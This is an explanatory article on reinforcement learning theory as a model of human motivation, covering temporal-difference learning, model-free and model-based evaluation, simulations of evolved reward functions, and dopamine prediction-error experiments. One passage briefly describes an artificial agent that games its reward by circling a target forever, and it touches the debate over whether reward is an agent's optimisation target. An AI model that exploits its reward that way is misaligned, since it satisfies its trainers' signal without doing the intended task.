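# Reinforcement learning theory as a model of human motivation

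## Fitness, reward, value and goals

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how animals and machines improve their behaviour by trial and error. The learner receives a numerical signal, the reward, learns to predict how much reward will follow each situation or action, and comes to prefer whichever it predicts will bring the most. The theory grew out of experiments on animal conditioning in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Computer scientists later turned it into algorithms, and in the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembled a quantity in those algorithms. Psychologists now also apply the theory to human motivation, including the pursuit of things that did not exist when the human brain evolved, such as money and good marks.

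A nurse works late for the overtime pay, drinks a diet cola on her break and takes a contraceptive pill before bed. Each action has a different explanation, though everyday speech calls all three "rewarding". The cola's sweetness triggers a reward through an innate mechanism, even though the drink contains no sugar. Money triggers no such reward in a newborn, so she must have learned what it brings. The pill has no taste, and swallowing it may never have felt good. She takes it because she knows it prevents pregnancy, which natural selection depends on.

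### Four terms and their order

Fitness is success in leaving descendants. Natural selection acts on it, but no animal senses it. A person's grandchildren, for example, are born decades after the acts that led to them, far too late for their number to guide the person's learning.

In the theory, reward is the internal signal that drives learning at a given moment, and things such as food or juice are outcomes. Other writers use the word differently. The neuroscientist Schultz (2015) uses "rewards" for objects whose function is to make us eat, drink and mate. The computer scientist Andrew Barto prefers "reward signal" for the number in the algorithm, so that nobody mistakes it for the food or the prize (Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*). An innate reward is an outcome that triggers the signal without any earlier pairing with another reward, as food does in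 a hungry animal. An acquired reward is an outcome that began neutral and that an animal or person has learned to seek for its own sake.

The reward function assigns a reward to each state of the body and the world. For example, it assigns more reward to sugar on the tongue when a person is hungry than when they are full, and a negative reward to a burn. Biologists call the function evolved or innate when the genome sets it. Value is the learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. A goal is an outcome that a person represents and acts to bring about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

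Natural selection shapes the reward function over many generations. Reward then trains value within a single life, and value and planning together produce goals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized the first step. They treated fitness as a score on a whole life history and asked which reward function would give a particular learner the highest average score across the environments it might be born into. They then searched for such functions using simulated animals.

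Their framework also distinguishes what evolution can supply from what an individual must learn. Food helps in every environment, so evolution can make it rewarding through a fixed rule. Where food grows varies from valley to valley, so each individual must learn it. A person's reproductive success doesn't change her reward function during her life. If the nurse has one child fewer than she might have had, any effect appears only in the make-up of later generations.

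### The temporal-difference rule

The standard account of how reward trains value is temporal-difference learning, so called because it compares predictions made at successive moments. At each step the learner computes a prediction error:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learner then corrects the old prediction by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

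new V(now) = old V(now) + α × error

The sum r + γV(next) is also an estimate, since V(next) is a prediction. But it includes one step of real experience that V(now) lacked, which is enough to learn from.

Suppose a light (the cue) comes on, and after a short wait the learner gets juice. The juice triggers a reward of 1, γ = 1, α = 0.5, and all values start at 0. Nothing follows the juice, so V(next) is 0 at the end of the wait. On the fourth trial, the experimenter leaves out the juice.

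| Trial | Juice | Error from cue to wait | V(cue) afterwards | Error at the end of the wait | V(wait) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | no | 0.375 | 0.6875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

On trial 1 the juice is a complete surprise, and the value of the wait rises from 0 to 0.5, half the value of the juice. The cue gains nothing, because the wait was still worth 0 when the light gave way to it. On trial 2 the wait is worth 0.5, so the step from cue to wait produces a positive error before any juice arrives, and V(cue) rises to 0.25. Value has moved back one step in time. Meanwhile, the error at the juice shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 over the first three trials. If the trials continued unchanged, both values would approach 1 and both errors would approach 0, so a fully predicted reward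 would produce no further learning.

Trial 4 shows that an error can be negative without anything unpleasant happening. The learner expected 0.875 and got nothing, so V(wait) drops by half. V(cue) still rises to 0.6875 on that trial because it was updated before the juice failed to arrive. It would fall only on a fifth trial, with an error of 0.4375 − 0.6875 = −0.25. A smaller γ would not change this pattern, but it would lower the cue's final value. With γ = 0.9, the cue would settle at 0.9 instead of 1, and cues further from the juice would settle lower still.

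In the formula, γV(next) has the same effect as r. As Barto points out, an increase in predicted reward therefore acts as a reward itself, and a learner can pick up an action that only turns on the light and produces no juice. In the same way, agreeing to an extra shift can become attractive to the nurse long before payday. The formula does not show whether she then seeks pay for itself or only for what it buys.

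The formula also has no term for pleasure; the r in it is a number, regardless of what the learner feels. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the pull of a cue or a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but according to the theory he developed with Terry Robinson, a person with advanced addiction may want a drug intensely and enjoy it little.

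### Cached and model-based evaluation

After trial 3 the cue has a value of 0.5, but cola or coins could have produced the same value as juice. A stored value that doesn't record the outcome behind it is called a cached value, and the learning that produces it is called model-free. In model-based evaluation, by contrast, the animal or person knows what leads to what, and works out the value of an action at the moment of choice by following its consequences forward.

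The two usually lead to the same action. To find out which one controls behavior, experimenters need a case in which they lead to different actions. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the classic one. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Psychologists call this step devaluation. When the experimenter returns the lever, pressing it delivers no pellets, so the rat cannot learn anything new about them during the test.

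A rat that relies on a cached value will press as much as before after the food is devalued, because nothing has happened at the lever to change that value. A rat that predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, and considers how much it now values pellets, will press less. In experiments, rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but carry on pressing after long training with one lever and one food. If two actions earn two different foods, rats remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training.

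Damage to different parts of the brain can have opposite effects on this behaviour. Rats without normal dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the forebrain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex lose that sensitivity even after only moderate training. Each kind of evaluation can apparently continue without the other, which is good evidence that the brain has more than one way of assigning value.

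Daw and colleagues propose that the brain keeps both caching and planning so that it can rely on whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time. Caching makes poor use of early experience. In the juice example, V(cue) is still 0 after one trial, while a learner with a map of the task would already know that the light leads to juice. But looking up a cached value takes little effort and gives a steady estimate, whereas following a long chain of consequences takes effort and accumulates errors. Planning should therefore dominate early in training and caching later, especially for actions several steps from the food. Simulations by Daw and colleagues reproduce this pattern. They used a stylised task and aimed to match the direction of the results rather than the exact numbers, so the uncertainty principle is a plausible explanation but not yet established.

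People mix model-free and model-based learning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 volunteers make about 200 pairs of choices for money. Each option at the first choice led to its own usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other screen the rest of the time. The two kinds of learner respond differently when a first choice leads to the unusual screen and the volunteer then wins. A model-free learner tends to repeat the first choice, because the win raises its cached value. A model-based learner switches, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. The volunteers' choices showed both tendencies, and the best-fitting mixture gave a median weight of 61% to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, which the researchers had expected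 to reflect only model-free prediction errors, also reflected model-based predictions. The distinction between the two computations is sound, but the brain may not carry them out in separate regions.

The distinction also clarifies what it means to have a goal. A model-based choice requires the person to represent an outcome, and that outcome is the goal. An action based on a cached value can look just as purposeful without a represented outcome guiding it. If the nurse buys a cola from the same machine every evening, whether or not she is thirsty, quenching her thirst may not be her goal.

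### Three gaps

Discussions of "misdirected" human motives often run together three differences that have separate causes.

**Reward differs from fitness.** In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask a question that Barto quotes: if descendants are the currency of evolutionary success, "why do people have utility for anything else?" A Simon Fraser University seminar abstract, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explains this by a difference in information. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, which the individual could hardly work out from its own descendants. But the individual can find out where the food is. A creature that cares about food directly, and uses local knowledge to get it, does what fitness requires without any idea of fitness.

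Eating is only a means to leaving descendants, but an innate reward for it makes the animal pursue it for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a paper on artificial learners, notes that evolved reward functions often do this because it speeds up learning, since the animal gets feedback at every meal instead of once a generation. The paper also describes how this can go wrong. An artificial agent that earns reward for approaching its target may circle the target forever and never arrive. Diet cola is a somewhat similar case. Sweetness was a useful sign of energy in fruit and honey, and the reward function still responds to sweetness as it always did, even when it comes from a sweetener that provides little or no energy. Contraception likewise leaves the innate reward of sex in place and prevents most of the births.

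**Learned value differs from present reward.** A learned value reflects past experience, and the world or the body can change faster than the value does. For example, an overtrained rat presses a lever for pellets that it would refuse to eat. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When tested while full, with no food delivered, they pressed as often as hungry rats. Once pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped within a few trials. They had never eaten that food while full, so they had to learn how little it was worth to them in that state.

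Value does not always lag behind reward, however. In an older experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto describes, rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry, and ran more slowly as soon as the experimenter tested them without first depriving them of food. They did not need to taste the food in their new state. Bodily condition can therefore affect behaviour directly, and the extent of the lag has to be determined case by case. Fitness does not enter into the explanation of any of these experiments. A value can be out of date even where the reward function suits the environment perfectly.

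**A goal may have no history of reward.** People adopt some goals in a moment, by thinking or because someone asks them to. Rigoli, a psychologist, gives the example of a volunteer whom an experimenter tells to read words on a screen and ignore the colours of the letters. The volunteer has the goal at once, although nobody has rewarded this performance before. Reward may still play a part, because the volunteer may see the task only as a means to be helpful, look capable or escape boredom. Those ends may well have a long history of reward, and planning connects the new goal to them. The same explanation could apply to the nurse's first pill. She had never taken one, but she already cared about her job, her sleep and her partner.

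Alternatively, reaching a goal, once a person has adopted it, may itself trigger reward. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose something close to this. They start from the setpoint, a target level such as normal body temperature, and suggest that people learn new setpoints for matters like financial stability or moral worth. Reward is then the reduction in distance between the present state and the target. De Font Reaulx describes the wider dispute as one between nativism, which holds that reward corresponds to something innate and simple, and a goal-based view. If the goal-based view is right, goals help to determine reward as well as the other way round, so the order given earlier needs a loop. The existence of new goals cannot settle the dispute, since both views allow for them.

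One act can involve more than one of these gaps. Suppose the nurse inherits a fortune and still eagerly takes every extra shift. The shifts now attract her more than the pay improves her life, so their learned value exceeds their present reward. If the extra hours also lead her to put off having children, her behaviour diverges from what would serve her fitness too, for a different reason.

### Maximising reward and wanting it

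Juechems and Summerfield observe that nothing in nature scores an animal's actions, a problem they call the reward paradox. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain through the ordinary senses, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning instead show reward arriving from the environment along its own channel, like points in a video game. The diagrams suit a laboratory in which an experimenter hands out juice, but they are misleading about animals.

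Singh and colleagues resolve this by splitting the environment into an external and an internal part and placing the "critic", the component that issues rewards, in the internal part. The "agent" is then only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and the rest of the body belongs to its environment. Every reward therefore comes from inside the animal, including the reward that juice triggers. The same glass of juice triggers a large reward signal in a thirsty monkey and hardly any in one that has already drunk a litre. A thought or a memory can also trigger the signal without any outside event.

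Juechems and Summerfield doubt that this redrawing can account for everything that affects reward. Hunger can easily be treated as a condition outside the learning system. But a hamburger is also worth less to a committed vegetarian, and it seems odd to treat her moral convictions as part of her environment. The objection casts doubt on the neat separation between a fixed critic and a learner that only follows the critic's scores. It doesn't challenge the claim that reward is located inside the animal, since convictions are inside the animal too.

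Many researchers accept what Sutton and Barto named the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call it one of their field's dogmas and argue for a more nuanced version. One difficulty, which *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out, is that researchers use "goal" both for maximising total reward and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon.

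"People maximise reward" means that learning pushes behaviour towards more of the reward signal. Prediction errors raise the value of whatever led to more of the signal than expected, and choices shift accordingly. This can happen without anyone knowing that the signal exists. "People want reward" is a different claim, because it implies that people represent the signal and act in order to get it. The nurse wants a cold drink, the rent paid and no pregnancy this year. She could read all the neuroscience there is and still not care about the activity of her own reward system. Some people do pursue a feeling for its own sake, as a drug user may seek a high, but that is one goal among others, and the theory does not equate the feeling with the signal.

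Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a parallel argument about artificial agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but that this does not mean the trained agent will value reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement depends partly on the algorithm. A program that plans by adding up predicted reward does choose its actions by reward, while one that repeats whatever worked before need not represent reward at all. Because humans seem to combine planning with habit, the answer for machines does not carry over to people in any simple way.

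The weaker claim, that people maximise reward, also has limits. Barto stresses that calling a process optimisation does not imply that it ever reaches the optimum, and the nurse's cached values will often be wrong. More seriously, for any behaviour one can invent a reward function that it would maximise, so the claim is testable only when someone can say in advance which outcomes trigger the reward signal, for example from brain recordings or newborns' reactions.

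## Simulated agents with evolved rewards

Researchers who study animals have to infer the reward function from behaviour or brain recordings. In a simulation, researchers can read the function directly because they wrote either it or the process that produced it. They can also replace it with another and compare the fitness each one yields, which lets them investigate why evolution did not make fitness itself the reward.

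### Why fitness makes a poor reward

The most direct reward function would give an animal a reward of 1 for each child born and 0 for everything else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of function fitness-based, because an animal's rewards over its lifetime add up to its fitness. It provides little feedback, since eating well and wasting time both bring a reward of 0 before the first birth. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that the animal would have to perform many unrewarded behaviours, perhaps many times over, before receiving the reward, and would be unlikely to do so by chance.

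How much this matters depends on the learner. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an agent with a full understanding of how the world works would do better by caring only about its number of descendants than by also caring about food and sex. A learner with unlimited time in an unchanging world could also manage with a fitness-based reward if its senses and learning rule were good enough. Neither case describes animals, which have short lives and start out knowing little.

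They also cannot measure fitness, but a simulator can. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for every living relative, weighted by the share of genes they have in common. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) also rewards agents for the survival and spread of their genes. In two simple environments, its agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Fitness can therefore work as a reward when something outside the agent measures it at every step.

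In the framework of Singh and colleagues, the best reward function is the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness. In symbols, suppose that a learner with reward function r lives in a randomly drawn environment and produces a life history h, which has a fitness score F(h). The optimal reward function, r*, is

r* = the candidate r with the highest expected F(h)

The expectation also averages over the chance events within each life.

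By definition, r* does at least as well as the fitness-based rewards if they are among the candidates. The experiments are informative because they show how large the advantage of r* is and which outcomes it rewards.

### Thirst in a world that counts only meals

In the first experiment, barriers divide a 6×6 grid into four connected rooms. Food is always in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ between environments. Eating relieves an agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

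Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. A life lasted 75,000 steps. The agents used Q-learning, a relative of the temporal-difference rule that learns a value for each action in each situation. The winning function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

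The top row matters most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Both numbers in that row are negative, which encourages exploration. An agent's action values start close to 0, so an action that it tries without success soon has a lower value than the actions it has not tried. The simplest fitness-based functions give 0 for hunger, so they don't encourage exploration in this way, and they did very badly.

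The difference between the two numbers, 0.04, is the penalty for each step of thirst while hungry. Under a fitness-based reward, a drink doesn't change the reward immediately and helps only if the agent reaches the food before thirst returns. The nearest possible food corner is five moves from the water, and the chance of staying free of thirst for five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For opposite corners, ten moves apart, it is about 35%. Many early drinks therefore lead to no meal, and the agent is slow to learn that drinking helps. With the penalty, a drink improves the reward at once. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst.

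A much larger penalty for thirst lowers fitness because the agent stays close to the water and eats too seldom. With a penalty of 0.4, five thirsty steps on the way back from the food would subtract 2 units of reward, twice the most that a step without hunger could earn in this experiment. With a penalty of 0.04, they subtract 0.2. Some of the losing reward functions kept their agents free of thirst far more of the time than the winning one did, but those agents had lower fitness.

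Each agent still has to find the food and the water and learn the route between them. Singh and colleagues mapped the learned behaviour of one agent, which went back and forth along the corridor joining the two. Its choices remained mostly random in the rooms it rarely visited.

### Boxes that pay later

The second experiment used the same grid with a closed box in two of the corners. To eat, an agent had to open a box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness again counted only meals. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

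In one condition, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The best reward function for this second condition gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. Although both values were negative, the difference was enough to make agents open boxes. In the condition with constant food, the best function gave a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box.

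In the second condition, there was no food during the first half of an agent's life, so no agent could have learned in that time to value boxes for the food in them. The reward for opening boxes came from the search, which scored each reward function on the agent's whole life, including the second half. An agent with the winning function spent its first 10,000 steps learning where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based function had to start learning at that point.

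Agents with the winning function ran back and forth between the boxes, while those with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running was better because a box took ten steps to close on average, and the trip between boxes usually took fewer. Some other functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat what was inside.

Programmers often speed up learning with shaping rewards, which are temporary bonuses whose influence disappears as the agent learns. Here a temporary bonus would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. The winning function resembles an animal's innate reward in that it has no such time limit.

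A later experiment by Singh and colleagues involved a reward that could more plausibly be called curiosity than the reward for half-open boxes. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that is visible only when the bird reaches it. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans ahead using a model of the world that it learns from experience, but the model is flawed because it predicts food wherever the bird has found food before. The researchers searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in that place.

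| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best mixture, mostly for actions not done recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Adding a reward for novelty made up for the bird's flawed model by sending it round the corridors systematically. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just searched might not need this reward, so the optimal reward function depends on the learner as well as on the world.

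### Information as a reward for monkeys

Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to reject Clark Hull's drive theory as an account of exploration. The theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, traced all motivation to bodily needs or to things that an animal had learned to associate with meeting those needs. On this account, an animal could come to like exploring because exploring had led to food. But hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much chance to associate exploring with food. Exploration also stays attractive without further pairing with food, whereas a learned cue for food usually loses its power once the food stops.

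Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested a narrower kind of curiosity in two macaque monkeys. On each trial a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets, saw a symbol, and a few seconds later received either a large or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whatever the monkey chose. The symbol showed which drink was coming if the monkey had chosen one colour, and was random if it had chosen the other. Within days one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other monkey nearly always.

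The monkeys might have used the information to prepare their mouths for the water and so enjoy it more. In a second version, an informative symbol always appeared well before the drink, and the monkeys chose only whether to see it immediately or after a delay. Both preferred to see it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

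The temporal-difference rule on its own does not predict this preference. Suppose the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0.2. The random symbol is then worth 0.6, and the two informative symbols also average 0.6. A learner rewarded only by water would have no reason to prefer either colour. The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. These responded more strongly to the informative target than to the random one, much as they responded more strongly to signs of more water.

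The simplest addition to the theory is a reward for the information itself, which *To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals, gives as one interpretation. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say that their experiment does not settle the mechanism. The good news of a large drink might count for more than the bad news of a small one, which would make the informative colour attractive without any reward for knowing. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* proposes that similar choices come from the enjoyment of looking forward to a reward.

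The experiment also does not show that the preference is innate. Knowing what was coming had often been useful to the monkeys before the experiment, so they might have learned to value information in general. Children's early exploration is better evidence of an innate preference, although it concerns a broader kind of curiosity. *A neural network for information seeking* suggests that evolution might favour such a preference because an animal that likes to resolve uncertainty will probably become better at finding out which information helps it get more reward. Like the agents that opened empty boxes, it would learn things before it had a use for them.

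### Evolution through birth and death

In the grid experiments, the researchers defined a fitness score and ranked reward functions by it. Nature has no such ranking, so other simulations select reward functions by letting agents reproduce and die.

In an early example, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. As Abrantes and colleagues describe the method, each agent is born with two small neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that evaluates the agent's situation. Evolution sets the starting state of both. During its life, the agent learns by using the second network's evaluations to adjust the first, while the second stays fixed. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than populations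 with only one. In Singh and colleagues' view, the evaluation network resembles learned value more than a reward function, because it judges situations directly. Their own agents inherit only the rewards and must learn the values themselves.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) also simulated the evolution of an inborn system for evaluating actions. They argued that such a system must evolve together with the behaviours it evaluates.

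Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, evolved the reward function itself. Their agents move around a flat enclosure looking for food. Eating raises an agent's energy and moving lowers it, and an agent with more energy is likelier to have offspring and less likely to die. The reward has two parts:

reward = (food weight × food eaten) + 0.01 × (movement weight × force of movement)

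Offspring inherited both weights from their single parent, with small random changes and an occasional large one. The weights started near 0 and could range from −10 to 10.

After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in almost every agent in all five runs of the simulation, and usually above 4. Selection had made food rewarding even though the program had no explicit rule favouring agents that ate. The movement weight varied between runs. In three it became slightly negative, which acts like mild fatigue and saves energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, so agents found vigorous movement rewarding even though it used up energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this reward helps newborns, who might otherwise sit still and never discover food, but hinders adults who already know how to forage.

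When food was very easy to find, selection was weak and neither weight showed much of a trend. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. The researchers think that learning mattered more there, which favoured rewards that saved energy.

### From simulated worlds to animals

The experiments by Singh and colleagues show that selection for eating alone can favour a reward for drinking, opening boxes or trying something new, provided the learner has limited time or a poor model of its world. This is a good reason not to expect evolution to have made fitness the only reward.

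These experiments give much weaker support to the claim that any particular animal reward is optimal. The searches were exhaustive or close to it, testing thousands of functions over many simulated lives, whereas natural selection works with whatever mutations happen to arise in living animals. The researchers also decided in advance what a reward could depend on, and a search limited to functions of hunger and the state of two boxes could not produce a love of music. The simulated worlds were tiny, and their rules stayed the same from one life to the next.

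Kanagawa and Doya's simulation avoids the exhaustive search, and its results are less consistent as a result. In the same environment, agents evolved a positive reward for movement in some runs and a negative one in others. A biologist who saw only the agents rewarded for moving could easily have invented an explanation for why that reward was optimal. The reward for food is safer to interpret as an adaptation, because it evolved in every run and is obviously connected to survival.

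### When the environment changes

An optimal reward function is optimal for a particular range of environments. Outside that range, it still assigns the same rewards, whether or not the rewarded behavior increases fitness. Learning cannot correct this, because an agent learns to get more of what its reward function rewards.

A change in the environment can also increase the importance of rewards that selection has barely acted on. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent that was not hungry received a reward of 1.0 if it was thirsty and 0.5 if it was not. This preference for thirst had little effect because the agent was almost always hungry. If thirst no longer prevented eating, a newborn agent with the same reward function would probably learn to stay at the food and eat while thirsty, which would happen to be good for its fitness. If the two rewards were swapped, it would have a reason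 to keep walking to the water, even though drinking would no longer help it eat.

Bailey simulated a harmful change in a small artificial ecosystem where creatures eat, mate and die. He chose their initial rewards by hand, including one for picking up coins, which are useless and take time and energy to collect. The population was safe at a steady supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but it always died out at 50 or more. The creatures spent so long collecting coins that they ate and reproduced too little.

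Bailey then raised the supply gradually to see whether the creatures could adapt. Those that kept learning lasted about 50% longer than those that did not, but with their rewards fixed, every population still died out, even when their bodies could evolve.

At least 80% of populations survived once mothers could pass on altered rewards, whether the supply of coins rose slowly or quickly. Offspring inherited a slightly higher reward for coins if their mother had earned more from coins than she expected at her age, and a lower one if she had earned less. Creatures that ignored coins had more offspring, so their rewards spread, and the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.04 or less. However, genes do not record a mother's experience in this way, so the process is closer to upbringing than to the evolution of an innate reward. When bodies could evolve as well, all 12 populations facing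 the faster increase died out, and so did all 12 in a version where the coins were strongly poisonous.

An animal's environment is never entirely stable, because it includes other animals. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when one agent's behaviour evolves, the behaviour its neighbours need for fitness changes too. The best reward function therefore changes along with the population, and evolution has no fixed end point at which reward and fitness match.

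## Dopamine neurons and the prediction of reward

In a simulated agent, the programmer can read the prediction error directly. To test whether animals learn the same way, researchers had to find something in the brain that rises and falls as the prediction error would. The best candidate is the firing of dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine onto other brain cells. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) puts the number of these neurons in a human brain at about 400,000. Most lie in two small midbrain areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibres reach many other regions, including the striatum.

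### Juice, a cue and missing juice

Schultz used electrodes to record the electrical impulses of single midbrain neurons in awake macaque monkeys. The monkeys received juice, sometimes without warning and sometimes after a visual cue. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing with the errors that the temporal-difference rule predicts. The table shows the comparison for a monkey that has learned what the cue means, with a reward of 1 for the juice and γ = 1.

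| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| Cue that predicts juice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| Juice after the cue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after the cue | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Falls |

When juice arrives without warning, the monkey has predicted nothing, so the error equals r. When the cue appears, r is 0 because no juice has arrived yet, and the error comes from V(next). The monkey cannot tell when the cue will appear, so its prediction jumps from 0 to 1 when it does. If another signal reliably came before the cue, then under the rule the burst of firing should move to that earlier signal.

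When the juice then arrives on time, r and V(now) cancel out, and the neurons keep firing at their usual rate. The monkey gets the same drink as when the juice is unexpected, so the neurons are not simply responding to juice. The drop in firing when the juice fails to arrive is even stronger evidence for a prediction, because nothing happens to the monkey at that moment. The neurons must receive some information about when the juice should come.

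Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments behaved like this. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes increases that last only one or two tenths of a second.

Dopamine responses seem to reflect how much the animal values the juice, so the r in the comparison does not stand for its volume in millilitres. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes two gambles that each gave a monkey 0.65 ml of juice on average. One gave either 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the other either 0.1 or 1.2 ml. When the researchers fed the recorded dopamine responses into a temporal-difference model, it learned a higher value for the riskier gamble, which matched the preference they had inferred from the monkeys' choices.

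The prediction also depends on what the animal believes is happening. Diederen and Fletcher describe an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and, on 90% of trials, received a reward after a variable wait. The longer a mouse waited, the more likely it was that no reward was coming. Dopamine neurons responded most to the rewards that came latest. A temporal-difference model reproduced this pattern once the researchers let it track the probability that a reward was still coming.

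### Creating an error where none was due

These recordings establish a correlation, so dopamine might drive learning or merely follow learning that takes place elsewhere. Earlier researchers tried to settle the question with drugs, electric currents and lesions. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that those methods affected many kinds of cell at once, and that drugs act over long periods. Optogenetics is much more precise. Researchers insert a gene for a light-sensitive channel into chosen neurons, then make those neurons fire by shining a laser through an optical fibre in the brain.

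Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, combined this method with blocking, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a sound already predicts food and a light is then added to it, rats learn little about the light, even though food follows it every time. Prediction-error theories explain this by assuming that all the cues present contribute to a single prediction. The sound already predicts a reward of 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no predictive value. Earlier recordings in monkeys had shown that dopamine neurons do not respond to the reward in this situation. If their firing carries the error, an artificial burst when the food arrives should make the animal learn about the light.

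Steinberg and colleagues first gave rats 14 or 15 sessions in which a 30-second sound meant they could get sugar water by entering a port. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. In the experimental group, a second of laser pulses activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area each time the sugar water arrived. One control group received the laser at the same moments but had neurons that did not respond to it. In the other control group, the neurons responded, but the laser came on between trials.

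The next day, the researchers presented the light alone, without sugar water or laser. On the first trial, the experimental rats spent more time in the port than either control group. When the researchers averaged all three test trials, the difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055, 28 rats). The difference should fade somewhat across trials, because each trial without sugar water gives the rats a reason to stop going to the port.

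A second experiment tested negative errors. The researchers trained 31 rats to expect sugar water after a sound and then replaced it with plain water. The control rats soon lost interest. Rats whose dopamine neurons were activated by a laser when the water arrived kept going to the port, and still reached it faster than the controls the next day, when the laser was off. The researchers found similar results when they later trained the same rats on a new sound and then withheld the drink. But the stimulation did not keep the rats' behaviour at its original level, perhaps because it did not fully cancel the natural drop in firing or because other circuits also suppress useless actions.

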